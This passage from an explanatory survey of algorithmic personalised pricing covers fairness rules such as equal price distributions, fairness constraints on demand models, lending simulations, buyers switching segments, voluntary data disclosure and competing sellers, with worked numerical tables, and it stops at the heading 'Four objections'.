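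One group can end up paying more than another without any prejudice. Cohen and colleagues list reasons one group may be willing to pay more, including less knowledge of rivals' prices, less bargaining and fewer lenders nearby. They also cite a finding that East Asian Americans are 1.5 times as likely as others to buy commercial test preparation. A model designed only to maximize profit could have learned to charge more in the ZIP codes where Princeton Review's prices were higher.

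Regulators have therefore looked at results as well as data. Cohen and colleagues quote Andrew Smith of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said of its reviews of algorithms, "regardless of the inputs, we review the outcomes". Some researchers build the same idea into the pricing model. In *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) leave the protected characteristic out of the model's inputs. They train a second model to predict it from what the pricing model has learned, and adjust the pricing model until the second model can no longer do so. They also penalise any gap between the groups' average prices.

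A ban on using the characteristic can even block a remedy, because a seller has to know who is in group B to offer them a lower price.

### Equal prices for buyers who cost the same to serve

Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, study a rule based on disparate impact. Among buyers who cost the same to serve, both groups must face the same distribution of prices. If 10% of these buyers in one group see a price of $50, then 10% of those in the other group must see it too. A lender could still charge more to borrowers who are more likely to default, but black and white borrowers with the same risk would have to face the same distribution of rates. Strack and Yang base the rule on American credit, housing and employment law as it stood in August 2025.

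The seller knows each buyer's value, cost and group, and one group tends to have higher values than the other. Under the rule, the seller can still charge different prices by matching each buyer in the low-value group with a buyer in the high-value group and offering both the same price. The two groups then face the same set of prices, and the seller only has to choose the most profitable pairs.

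Suppose the groups are the same size and the good costs the seller nothing. If two paired groups value the good at 7 and 8, the seller earns 14 by charging 7 and only 8 by charging 8, so it charges 7. If they value it at 1 and 10, the seller charges 10 and loses the sale to the other group. The seller therefore does best with pairs whose values are close together, or pairs in which one value is so low that losing that sale hardly reduces revenue.

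The table shows the best pairs for a small market where the low-value group has buyers with values 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the high-value group has buyers with values 2, 5, 8 and 10.

| Value in the low-value group | Value in the high-value group | Price for both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | The buyer with value 1 is priced out |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | The buyer with value 3 gains 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Nobody gains |
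| 7 | 8 | 7 | The buyer with value 8 gains 1 |

Both groups face prices of 2, 5, 7 and 10, so the seller passes the test. It earns 38, compared with 41 if it could charge everyone their exact value. The buyers gain 2 in total, and the remaining 1 is lost because the buyer with value 1 doesn't buy.

Strack and Yang prove that the same pattern holds in general. Buyers with high values pay the full amount the good is worth to them, some buyers with low values are priced out, and only buyers in between pay less than it is worth to them. The seller offers high prices to people it knows will refuse so that it can charge the same prices to buyers with higher values in the other group. In the full model, it also offers such prices to some low-value buyers in the high-value group.

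The rule barely restrains the seller. In an example with exponentially distributed values, the seller still gets at least 95% of the total surplus, whereas a uniform price would leave it with less than 40%. Strack and Yang prove that the seller always gets more than half of the surplus. They also find that a group with a larger share of the market keeps less surplus, because the seller gains more by fitting its prices to that group. A protected group that makes up most of the customers may therefore gain almost nothing.

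The seller also uses buyers' group membership to comply, which a ban on disparate treatment would prevent. In the full solution, two buyers with the same value and cost can face different prices because they belong to different groups. If the law also forbade this, the seller would have to equalise the groups' prices another way, and charging everyone the same price would always comply.

### Why a stricter rule can backfire

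Equal price offers mean little to buyers who cannot pay the price. A stricter rule would require equal outcomes, meaning that the same share of each group buys and the groups pay the same prices. The seller could then no longer pair a buyer who values the product at 1 with one who values it at 10 and sell to only one of them.

The seller's best response is to pair the buyers by rank, from lowest with lowest to highest with highest, and charge each pair the lower of its two values. In the small market, the pairs have values of 1 and 2, 3 and 5, 5 and 8, and 7 and 10, so the prices are 1, 3, 5 and 7.

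| | Same prices offered | Same prices offered and paid |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus of the low-value group | 1 | 0 |
| Surplus of the high-value group | 1 | 9 |
| Seller's profit | 38 | 32 |
| Buyers who go without | 1 | 0 |

The low-value group now has the lower value in every pair, so each of its members pays what the good is worth to them. The high-value group gets all the buyers' surplus. Strack and Yang prove that the stricter rule never raises the low-value group's average surplus and never lowers the high-value group's, compared with the weaker rule. If the low-value group is poorer, the stricter rule moves money from the seller to the richer group.

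Whether this counts as harm depends on what a regulator wants to protect. The buyer with value 1 now gets the good, though their surplus is still zero. Getting the good matters if it is a vaccine, for example. The high-value group may also be the disadvantaged one, if its members are willing to pay more because they have fewer alternatives. The stricter rule would then help the people it was meant to help.

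A regulator could try to avoid these problems by requiring the groups to have the same average surplus. Strack and Yang point out that perfect price discrimination meets that requirement, because it leaves both groups with no surplus.

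## Does a fair prediction lead to a fair price?

The rules in the last section apply to the prices a seller charges or to who ends up buying. Most research on fair machine learning instead applies rules to a model's predictions. A seller could make its demand model treat groups equally and then choose the most profitable prices. The prices can still be unequal, and buyers can end up worse off than under a model without the fairness rule.

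### What the usual tests measure

Researchers often apply three tests to a model that predicts whether people will buy:

- Equal error means that the predictions are equally accurate, on average, for each group.
- Statistical parity means that the average prediction is the same for each group.
- Calibration means that predicted chances match what happens in each group. For example, of the buyers with a predicted chance of 30%, 30% buy.

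Suppose the seller in the earlier example has correctly learned the demand lines of groups A and B by charging 2 or 4 at random. Its model is then perfectly calibrated, and the seller uses it to charge group A 5 and group B 3.

This model fails statistical parity because, at a price of 2, it predicts that 80% of A and 67% of B will buy. To pass at every price, it would have to use the same demand line for both groups. The best-fitting line predicts that a share 1 − p/7.5 of each group will buy at price p, which leads to a price of 3.75 for everyone. The model then predicts that half of each group will buy, but 62.5% of A and 37.5% of B actually do. Equal predictions therefore don't give the groups equal access, and the model is no longer calibrated for either group.

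All three tests compare predictions with each other or with purchases, so none of them checks the price. The best price depends on how fast demand falls as the price rises, and two equally accurate models can give very different estimates of that.

### An early warning from lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues showed in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) that a fairness rule can hurt the disadvantaged group. They simulated a bank that uses credit scores to decide who gets a loan. A borrower's score rises 75 points if they repay and falls 150 if they default, so a loan raises their expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it lends only when the chance of repayment is above 80%.

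People whose chances of repaying lie between two-thirds and 80% would benefit from loans they cannot get. A rule that makes the bank lend a little more to a group therefore helps that group, but one that makes it lend to many people below two-thirds lowers the group's average score.

A simulation of bank lending used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% black and 82% white. When the bank had to lend to the same share of each group, the black group's average score fell. The smaller a group is, the cheaper it is for the bank to comply by lending more to that group instead of turning away good borrowers in the larger one. Equal opportunity, a rule that requires lending to the same share of each group's members who would repay, left the black group about as well off as having no rule. When a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank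 lent less and neither rule harmed the black group.

Liu and colleagues used real scores but assumed how those scores would change. They also found that the rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates a group's scores, because it then lends that group too little to begin with.

This kind of harm does not apply directly to most goods, because a buyer gains from a lower price, while a borrower who can't repay a loan ends up worse off. But the lending result shows that the effect of a rule depends on the decisions that follow.

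Later simulations support part of this finding. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, modelled applicants who stop applying after too many refusals. A lender trained for equal opportunity met that rule early and then behaved like a lender that only maximizes profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the lender had to narrow the gap in average wealth between groups, nearly everyone got loans and the lender earned two-thirds of the maximum profit. But a default in this simulation leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so the simulation cannot test whether lending too much harms borrowers.

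*Systemic Fairness* (2023) reports a more optimistic result. In its simulated lending market, the gap between groups in approval rates for good borrowers shrank over time because repaying raised people's scores and defaulting lowered them, which made good borrowers easier to identify. These score changes also widened the gap between people with high and low scores.

Fu and colleagues, cited in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), found that requiring similar results for each group can leave everyone worse off, including the protected group, because firms then have less reason to make their models accurate.

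### Equal error can raise or lower the price

Elmachtoub and colleagues studied what happens when a seller applies such tests to a demand model. They assume two groups with linear demand. The seller knows how many people would buy at a price of zero and estimates only each group's price sensitivity, which is how much demand falls for each extra unit of price.

Some groups are harder to predict than others, even with a correct model and unlimited data. In the example, purchases in B are closer to a coin toss. The average squared error of the correct model is 0.222 for B and 0.2 for A. Nothing can improve the predictions for B, so the seller can equalise the errors only by making its predictions for A worse. If *s* is its estimate of A's price sensitivity, the error for A is

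0.2 + 10 × (s − 0.1)²

where 0.1 is the true sensitivity and 10 is the average squared price that visitors saw. This equals 0.222 when *s* is about 0.147 or 0.053. The table shows what each estimate does to A, with money amounts per buyer.

| | Correct model | Sensitivity too high | Sensitivity too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated sensitivity of A | 0.1 | 0.147 | 0.053 |
| Price for A | 5 | 3.40 | 9.46 |
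| Share of A that buys | 50% | 66% | 5% |
| Seller's profit from A | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.51 |
| Consumer surplus in A | 1.25 | 2.18 | 0.01 |

Both wrong models pass the test and fit the data equally well, but one gives A a bargain and the other prices out almost everyone in A. Elmachtoub and colleagues point out that standard software returns one solution, determined by its internal settings, without looking for the other. Group B, which has the less accurate predictions, gains nothing from the rule because its price is 3 in every column.

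If the software picked between the two solutions at random, the average surplus in A would be 1.10, less than with the correct model. Underestimating price sensitivity raises the price more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that when the choice is random, average consumer surplus and total surplus fall as the rule gets stricter, up to a point.

### Fairness in the model or in the price

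A seller can avoid this problem by applying price fairness or demand fairness directly, either when it sets prices or when it estimates demand. In the first case, it keeps its best demand estimates and chooses the most profitable prices that meet the rule. In the second, it chooses the estimates that fit the data best among those whose profit-maximising prices meet the rule. This deliberately distorts the model so that the pricing team can go on maximising profit.

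The table compares the two rules for groups A and B. The first rule halves the price gap when the good is free to supply. The second requires the same share of each group to buy when the good costs 2 to supply. Amounts are for a pair of buyers, one from each group.

| | Price for A | Price for B | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 0, no rule | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Half the price gap, estimation stage | 4.21 | 3.21 | 3.93 | 2.32 |
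| Half the price gap, pricing stage | 4.38 | 3.38 | 3.94 | 2.16 |
| Cost of 2, no rule | 6 | 4 | 2.27 | 1.13 |
| Equal shares, estimation stage | 6.54 | 3.92 | 2.24 | 0.96 |
| Equal shares, pricing stage | 6.25 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 1.13 |

Applying the rule at the estimation stage is better for buyers under the first rule, which narrows the price gap, and worse under the second, which equalises the share of each group that buys. A's price sensitivity is low, so a small change in the estimate moves A's price a lot. The model that fits best therefore meets either rule mostly by moving A's price. It lowers that price to narrow the gap but raises it to equalise the shares, because a larger share of A than of B was buying.

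Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for small amounts of fairness when the groups have the same number of potential buyers and the same average squared price in the past data. In other cases it can reverse. For A and B, it reverses if A's past prices were more than about 2.15 times as high as B's, because the seller can then estimate A's price sensitivity more precisely from the data. Where a fairness rule helps buyers most can therefore depend on how the seller discriminated in the past.

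When the aim is to help the worst-off, for example by capping prices, buyers in this model pay the same prices whether the seller acts at the estimation stage or the pricing stage. With a cap of 4, group A pays 4 and group B still pays 3. At the pricing stage, the seller lowers A's price only to the cap, because lowering it further would reduce its profit. At the estimation stage, the seller raises A's estimated sensitivity only from 0.1 to 0.125, because raising it further would make the fit worse. B's estimate doesn't depend on A's, so it doesn't change.

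This no longer holds when the model uses many features of each buyer. Changing the estimates to bring the highest prices under a cap then changes other buyers' prices too.

### When the model misjudges one group

A seller can also accidentally misestimate a group's price sensitivity. In one of Elmachtoub and colleagues' examples, the good costs nothing to supply, and one group's buyers have values for it spread evenly from 0 to 4. The seller estimates the group's sensitivity at 0.232 instead of the true 0.25.

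The seller believes its best price is 1 / (2 × 0.232), or about 2.16, when it is really 2. At 2.16, 46% of the group buys instead of 50%. Average consumer surplus falls 15%, from 0.5 to 0.425, while profit falls only 0.6%, from 1 to 0.994. Small pricing errors cost the seller little because profit is almost flat around the best price, but every rise in price hurts buyers. The seller therefore has little reason to look for errors of this size.

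A price cap of 2 would correct the error and make both the seller and the buyers better off. Any cap from 2.16 down to about 1.85 would earn the seller at least as much as it does at 2.16. Elmachtoub and colleagues use the example to show that fairness need not reduce profit. But the cap helps the seller only because it was overcharging. If it had overestimated the group's sensitivity, it would already be charging less than 2, and lowering the price further would reduce its profit.

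Noisy data can raise a group's average price even when errors in both directions are equally likely. If the seller is as likely to estimate 0.2 as 0.3, it charges either 2.50 or 1.67. The average price is then 2.08, and average surplus falls from 0.5 to 0.48. A group with few past customers could therefore pay slightly more simply because the seller knows less about it.

### The Swedish vaccine data

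Elmachtoub and colleagues tested these rules on the Swedish survey about the tick-borne encephalitis vaccine that Kallus and Zhou also used. They kept the 1,151 people who had complete answers and had never had the vaccine, and split them into two groups by income, with the cutoff at 20,000 kronor. Their model used the price and facts such as age, education, health and knowledge of the disease to predict each person's chance of buying. They assumed that a dose costs the seller 50 kronor.

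The survey could not show what each person would have done at other prices, so the researchers fitted a demand curve to the answers, treated it as the truth and used it to generate new purchases. They trained the model on 80% of the people and measured the results on the remaining 230 or so. In the table, 100 is the result with no fairness rule.

| Rule | Estimation stage: profit | Estimation stage: consumer surplus | Pricing stage: profit | Pricing stage: consumer surplus |
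|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error | 99.6 | 91.9 | – | – |
| 40% off the gap in average prices | 99.4 | 111.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Equal average prices | 99.3 | 106.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 40% off the gap in shares buying | 89.2 | 57.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Equal shares buying | 93.1 | 111.3 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Strictest price cap | 87.5 | 155.8 | 94.8 | 132.5 |
| Strictest minimum chance of buying | 56.6 | 213.2 | 99.1 | 104.3 |

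Equalising prediction error reduced buyers' surplus by about 8% without benefiting the seller. Equalising average prices between the income groups was again better for buyers at the estimation stage than at the pricing stage. Most of that gain must have come from a distorted model that happened to set lower prices overall, because closing the gap completely at the pricing stage changed almost nothing.

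For equal shares, Elmachtoub and colleagues conclude that applying the fairness rule at the pricing stage is better for both the seller and buyers than applying it at the estimation stage. Their figures support this at every level they tested up to closing 80% of the gap, but when the rule closed the gap completely, buyers did better with the estimation stage. Consumer surplus with the estimation stage ranged from 57 to 111 as the rule tightened, and some of this variation may be noise because the test included so few people.

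The researchers also tested a seller whose model assumed the wrong shape of demand curve. The seller could still narrow the price gap between groups, because it sets the prices itself. But when it tried to equalise the share of each group that buys, the gap between those shares grew, even though the model predicted that it would close.

Osei (2026), in *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines*, studied the same problem in dividing a budget between groups. Suppose each unit of money gives one person a benefit of 4 and a person from another group a benefit of 2. If they share one unit, giving the first person a third and the second two-thirds makes their benefits equal. If a model wrongly predicts a benefit of 3 per unit for both, an even split appears fair, but their actual benefits are then 2 and 1.

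In Osei's test on American census data, equalising the predicted amounts for two groups left 34% of the true income disparity in California and 36% in Texas. The remaining disparity was not visible in the predictions. In simulations, better predictions reduced it, but adding more people with equally noisy predictions did not.

### Who applies the rule?

If the data scientists apply the rule when they estimate demand, the rest of the firm can work as before. Elmachtoub and colleagues see this as an advantage when the pricing software is a black box, or when sales staff earn commission and care only about profit. Applying the rule at this stage also takes less computing when there are many customers, because the firm adjusts a limited number of model settings instead of a separate price for each person.

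But the firm then has a demand model it knows to be wrong. Anyone who uses it to plan stock will inherit the error. Pricing staff who run their own tests may find that other prices earn more and switch to them, which would undo the rule.

If the firm applies a fairness rule when it sets prices, it keeps its most accurate model and can make the rule stricter for one product and looser for another without retraining the model. But it depends on the people who set prices to follow a rule that costs them profit. A manager can check the rule by looking at the prices, whereas finding a deliberate distortion in a model requires comparing it with one trained without the rule. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) argues for building fairness into both stages.

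On a marketplace with independent sellers, the platform makes the predictions and the sellers set the prices, so the platform can apply a rule only through what it tells the sellers. Even if it gave each seller predictions that were equally accurate for every group, the sellers could still charge A 5 and B 3. Banerjee and colleagues make a related point, that researchers should judge a prediction by its effects in the larger system that uses it.

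## What changes when predictions are wrong, buyers react or sellers compete?

The segmentations described so far assume that the intermediary knows exactly what each buyer would pay and what the good costs to supply, that buyers stay in their assigned segments, and that there is only one seller. Some of the results hold without these strong assumptions, but others change a great deal.

### Wrong predictions

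In an earlier example, 50 buyers valued the product at 1 and 50 valued it at 3. An intermediary that knew every buyer's value grouped all the low-value buyers with 25 high-value ones. The seller charged 1 in that segment instead of 3, and buyers gained 50 in total.

Suppose the intermediary instead uses a model that labels each kind of buyer correctly 90% of the time. The 50 buyers labelled "low" include five high-value buyers, and the 50 labelled "high" include five low-value ones. The intermediary can still create a cheap segment from everyone labelled "low" and about 41% of those labelled "high". This segment has about 47 low-value buyers and half as many high-value ones, so the seller is still willing to charge 1. The table also shows what happens if the seller has the labels and sets the most profitable price for each.

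| Accuracy of the labels | Buyers' total gain if the seller uses them | Buyers' total gain if the intermediary uses them to help buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50 |
| 90% | 10 | 47 |
| 70% | 30 | 36 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |

When the seller uses the labels, some errors help buyers, because high-value buyers wrongly labelled "low" pay only 1. At 60% accuracy, the group labelled "low" includes so many high-value buyers that the seller charges everyone 3. Labels less than two-thirds accurate do not change any price in this market.

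The intermediary also has to know how accurate its model is. If it treated the 90% labels as exact, it would combine the 50 buyers labelled "low" with 25 of those labelled "high". That segment would have 27.5 high-value buyers on average, so the seller would earn 82.5 by charging 3 but only 75 by charging 1. The seller would therefore charge 3, and this small excess of high-value buyers would eliminate the buyers' entire gain, whereas including slightly too few would reduce it only a little.

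Noise matters less for the rule that two groups must face the same distribution of prices. Strack and Yang show that their method for finding the seller's best prices under that rule still works when the seller has only a noisy signal of each buyer's value.

### Unknown costs and unknown markets

An intermediary may know its buyers well but not the seller's costs. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller*, the intermediary knows how likely each possible cost is, but only the seller knows the actual cost.

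Suppose the good in the market above costs either 0 or 0.2 to supply, with equal probability. A seller with a cost of 0 will charge 1 in a segment of 50 low-value buyers and up to 25 high-value ones. A seller with a cost of 0.2 earns less from each sale at that price, so it will charge 1 only if the segment has at most 20 high-value buyers. If the intermediary knew the cost, buyers would gain 50 when it is 0 and 40 when it is 0.2, an average of 45. If it doesn't know the cost, the best it can do for buyers is to include 20 high-value buyers every time, and buyers gain 40. The seller gets the other 5 on average, as extra profit when its cost is 0.

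If the higher cost were 0.8, the intermediary would do better to include all 25, even though the seller would then charge 3 whenever its cost is high. Buyers would gain 25 on average, compared with 30 if the intermediary knew the seller's cost.

The paper proves that two corners of the surplus triangle, including the buyer-optimal one, can therefore be unattainable. It also gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best segmentation under any weighting of the buyers' and the seller's gains.

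*Robust Price Discrimination* (2024) assumes that the intermediary does not even know how likely each cost is. It proves that some segmentation always limits what buyers lose because of this to 1/e, or about 37%, of the most they could gain if the seller's cost were zero. In the example, the loss is at most about 18 out of 50, whatever the cost.

A regulator that writes one rule for many markets may know even less. *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown* assumes that the regulator knows only which values buyers might place on the product, and studies which combinations of profit and consumer surplus any market with those values could produce.

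Take a market with nine buyers, three each with values 1, 2 and 3. The seller earns 12 at the uniform price of 2, and the best segmentation gives buyers 6. Now suppose that three buyers have value 1, two have value 2 and four have value 3. The most the seller can earn from a single price is still 12, but segmentation can now give buyers 7:

- A segment with three, one and two buyers at the three values has a price of 1, and its buyers gain 5.
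- A segment with one buyer of value 2 and two of value 3 has a price of 2, and its buyers gain 2.

No market of nine buyers with these values can give buyers more than 7 when the seller earns 12. If values can be anything up to some maximum, average consumer surplus never exceeds 1/e of that maximum. So a regulator that knows only that nobody would pay more than $100 can conclude that buyers gain at most about $37 each on average. This result does not show how to choose the segments.

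### Buyers who switch segments

Buyers can sometimes change how a seller classifies them. For example, the online games shop Steam sets prices by region, which it infers from internet addresses. Kuang and colleagues note that buyers can use virtual private networks to get the prices charged in poorer countries.

In this model, buyers first choose a segment, and the seller then sees who is in each segment and sets a price for it. A segmentation is strategy-proof if no buyer can gain by moving, taking into account that the move may raise the price. Suppose that in the market with values 1 and 3, the cheap segment contains all 50 low-value buyers but only 20 high-value ones. Another high-value buyer could join without changing the price and would gain 2. High-value buyers keep joining until the segment has 25 of them, because one more would lead the seller to charge 3.

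The seller then earns no more from the low-price segment by charging 1 than by charging 3, so it makes only its uniform-price profit when buyers can switch freely. No buyer in a strategy-proof segmentation pays more than the uniform price.

Letting buyers switch segments freely does not guarantee them the largest possible gain, because low-value buyers gain nothing in either segment and have no reason to choose the low-price one. If only 20 of them choose it, only ten high-value buyers can join before the seller would do better by raising the price, and buyers' total gain is 20 instead of 50.

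Kuang and colleagues also work out what happens when switching has a downside for the buyer, such as lost time. The table shows the possible outcomes per buyer when values of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common.

| Cost of switching | Seller's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 1 to just under 2 | 1.33 to 1.67 | 0 to 0.67 |
| 2 or more | 1.33 to 2 | 0 to 0.67 |

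Small costs make no difference here, but a cost of 1 is enough to remove the buyers' guaranteed gain. The cost can also represent inattention, if buyers do not notice gains below a certain size.

The protection also depends on the seller charging one price per segment, so it fails if the seller can identify individual buyers' values. It assumes, too, that buyers can tell when one more arrival would raise the price, which shoppers on a large website could hardly know.

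Hiding can also backfire. *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024) models a seller that uses one buyer's purchase to estimate how much a friend would pay, since friends often have similar tastes. Two friends who both want a new game can avoid discussing it online so that their tastes appear to differ. In the model, only buyers who value the product highly do this, and they can end up worse off. They lose the pleasure of talking about the game, and the seller, which expects some buyers to hide, does not assume that silent friends have different tastes. The seller's revenue barely changes, so Lin and colleagues advise sellers to be open about using such data.

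### Refusing a good price to get a better one

Buyers can also mislead an algorithm by refusing an offer they would otherwise accept. *Bargaining with Algorithms* (Porat, 2024) tested whether people learn to do this, using 1,207 American adults and a $10 Walmart gift card.

Everyone was first offered the card for $7. An algorithm then raised the price by $1 after each purchase and lowered it by $1 after each refusal, for up to four rounds. Participants had a fresh $10 to spend in each round. One in ten received the result of one random round, so buying a card in one round did not make a card in the next round less useful.

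Someone who values the card at $8 gains $1 by buying it for $7, but the price then rises to $8 and they have nothing more to gain. If they refuse, they can buy it for $6 in the next round and gain $2. Refusing only makes sense if there is a next round, and participants learned that a round was their last only when it began. Porat could therefore compare people who had a reason to refuse with people who did not.

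In the first round, the two groups bought equally often. In the second, after everyone had seen the price change once, 45% of those in their last round bought the card, compared with about 29% of those who expected to play again. The gap in the third round was smaller and could have been due to chance.

A third set of participants received a clear warning that their decisions might affect later prices. Only 25% of them bought the card in the second round. At the end, Porat asked all participants how much the card was worth to them. Among warned participants whose second-round price was no higher than the value they gave, 55% still refused to buy. Without the warning, 24% refused such a price in their last round. The values participants gave are rough, since many chose the middle answer, $5, and some had paid more than the amount they gave.

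Two other groups got the warning and could also stop the algorithm from using their decision whether to buy, which kept the price unchanged. One group chose before deciding whether to buy, like shoppers who refuse cookies, and the other chose afterwards, like people who ask a company to delete their data. The best strategy for participants was to block the data when they bought the card and allow it when they did not. They allowed it about 80% of the time, and were about 16 percentage points more likely to allow it when they did not buy the card.

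The experiment shows that people can learn to bargain with a simple algorithm, but shoppers rarely see one decision change a price so directly. Porat also excluded the 24% of participants who failed a test of the instructions, so the rest were probably more attentive than most shoppers. If real buyers did behave this way, a seller that assumed everyone who refused a price valued the product less would underestimate what some of them would pay.

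### Buyers who reveal something about themselves

Laws that let people control their data usually offer a choice between sharing it and keeping it private. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2020) examines whether this choice helps buyers, assuming that they can prove what they reveal.

Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the good costs nothing to supply and the uniform price is 5. If buyers must reveal either their exact value or nothing, none of them can do better than under the uniform price. Anyone who reveals their value pays that full amount, so everyone with a value above the price for silent buyers stays silent. The seller therefore never charges silent buyers less than 5. Buyers may even lose all the benefit they got under the uniform price. If the seller assumes that silent buyers have a value of 10, it charges them 10,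 and nobody benefits from staying silent.

Buyers do better if they can prove that their value lies within a range. Suppose buyers reveal only whether their value is between 5 and 10, between 2.5 and 5, and so on, with each range half as wide as the one before. The seller earns most by charging the lowest value in each range (5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on), so everyone buys. A buyer with a value of 4 cannot claim to be in a cheaper range because the claim has to be true. Revealing some other range that contains 4 doesn't help either, if the seller assumes that anyone who does so has the highest value in it.

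| Per buyer | Uniform price | Everyone reveals their exact value | Everyone reveals a range | Buyer-optimal segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | 1.25 | 0 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Seller's profit | 2.5 | 5 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| Total surplus | 3.75 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With ranges, buyers with values up to 5 gain, nobody loses, and the seller also earns more. Buyers get less than in the buyer-optimal segmentation, but no intermediary has to assign them to segments. They need a trusted way to prove a range, such as a service that checks their details and passes on only part of them. They also need to use the same ranges, because everyone revealing everything is still a possible outcome.

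### Competing sellers

When sellers compete, their information about buyers can benefit the buyers. According to Ali and colleagues, the economists Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives showed in 1988 that two competing firms will both personalise their prices, even though they would together earn more if neither did.

In a simple model, two shops stand at opposite ends of a street two miles long. Buyers live evenly along it, each needs one unit from either shop, and travelling a mile costs them 1. Distance can also represent how far a product is from what the buyer wants. If supplying the good costs nothing and each shop sets one price for all buyers, both charge 2.

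If both shops know where each buyer lives, the average price on the street falls from 2 to 1. For example, a buyer half a mile from one shop is a mile and a half from the other. The farther shop would cut its price almost to zero to win this buyer, so the nearer one can charge only 1, the difference in travel costs. The table shows one shop's average profit per buyer on the street, assuming that a shop with a single price posts it first and a shop that personalises then responds.

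| | Rival charges one price | Rival personalises |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges one price | 1 | 0.25 |
| Shop personalises | 1.125 | 0.5 |

Each shop earns more by personalising its prices, whatever its rival does. But when both shops personalise, each earns half of what it would if neither did.

Buyers can do better still by choosing which shop to inform. Ali and colleagues show that buyers within half a mile of the middle should reveal their location to both shops, and everyone else should reveal it only to the farther one. For this second group, the farther shop cuts its price to zero, and the nearer shop charges 1 because it knows only that the buyer is somewhere in its half-mile. The average price falls to 0.75. So with two sellers, even an all-or-nothing choice about disclosure helps buyers, as long as they can make it separately for each seller.

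Competition has this effect only if buyers would consider both sellers. If buyers on the same street value the good at only 1, nobody would travel more than a mile for it, and each shop is a monopolist in its own half of the street. With single prices, each shop charges 0.5, half the buyers buy, and average consumer surplus is 0.125. If the shops know where each buyer lives, all the buyers buy but pay everything the good is worth to them, and the shops' profits double.

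*The Source of Data Value* (Liu, Lu and Wang, 2026) cites work, including Rhodes and Zhou (2024), on how the effect of personalised pricing on profits depends on conditions such as the share of potential buyers who buy, how different the products are and how accurately firms can target their prices.

Liu and colleagues study what sellers would pay a platform for data about buyers. The table suggests why sellers might pay for data that hurts them. If its rival has the data, a shop earns 0.25 without it and 0.5 with it, so it would pay up to 0.25 for the data. Yet each shop would earn 1 if the platform sold no data. A platform that also takes a share of sales has to weigh its data fees against the income it loses when prices fall.

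This changes if buyers can refuse to share their data and still buy anonymously. In the model, every buyer at least slightly dislikes sharing data, and a seller can't commit in advance to rewarding it. Buyers therefore share nothing when only one seller would get the data, so no seller has to worry about a rival that has it.

### Side effects of other people's privacy choices

One buyer's decision to reveal or hide data can change the price that others pay. In the earlier example with groups A and B, values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in A and from 0 to 6 in B, and the uniform price is 3.75. If everyone in B proves their group to get the lower price of 3, the seller knows the remaining buyers are in A and charges them 5. A member of B who preferred to stay anonymous would also be charged 5.

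Liu and colleagues find a similar problem in their model, where voluntary disclosure can raise prices for anonymous buyers. They propose capping the anonymous price at what it would be without any data. The table applies this to one buyer from each of groups A and B.

| | Uniform price | B reveals its group | B reveals its group, anonymous price capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for A | 3.75 | 5 | 3.75 |
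| Price for B | 3.75 | 3 | 3 |
| Seller's profit | 3.75 | 4 | 3.84 |
| Consumer surplus | 2.38 | 2 | 2.70 |

With the cap, nobody pays more than the uniform price, and the seller still earns more than it would without the data. But a regulator would have to know what the uniform price would have been, and the seller would have a reason to overstate it.

Buyers who hide their group can also hurt other buyers. If half of group A passed as members of B, the seller's best price for buyers who appear to be in B would rise from 3 to 3.46. The real members of B would pay more even though their own behavior hadn't changed.

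Privacy choices also affect the data a seller learns from. In *Data Privacy in Pricing*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) study what happens when a firm must delete old data and when some customers hide theirs. They find that both bias the firm's estimates of demand, and that the resulting price changes are larger if the firm personalised its prices more in the past.

Suppose the seller used to choose prices at random, charging members of A either 4 or 6 and members of B either 2 or 4. A new rule then makes the seller delete its records of buyers' groups. This confounds the remaining data, as in the earlier pricing example, so buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. The straight line that best fits the pooled data gives a best price of 5.75 for everyone, instead of 3.75. Only 4% of group B would buy at that price, and profit from a pair of buyers would fall to 2.68.

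Chen and colleagues find that when only some customers hide their data, prices move in opposite directions for those who hide it and those who do not. This can harm low-income people who care about privacy. Firms can estimate how uncertain their models have become, but using that estimate to correct prices can make large errors more likely.

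## What do buyers object to, and what do laws now require?

*Does Everyone Have a Price?* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) reports surveys of two samples chosen to represent the Dutch population, of 1,233 and 1,202 people. A large majority thought that online price discrimination was unfair and unacceptable and should be banned. But respondents disliked some decades-old pricing practices almost as much, so they were not objecting only to algorithms.

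Self-interest does not fully explain buyers' dislike of price discrimination either. In a 2005 American survey led by the communications scholar Joseph Turow, most respondents objected even to a shop charging them less than other people to keep them as customers.

These surveys measure what people think of a practice described to them, and people may act differently when offered a discount. In Porat's gift-card experiment, participants who could stop the algorithm from using their decisions let it use them about 80% of the time.

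### Four objections

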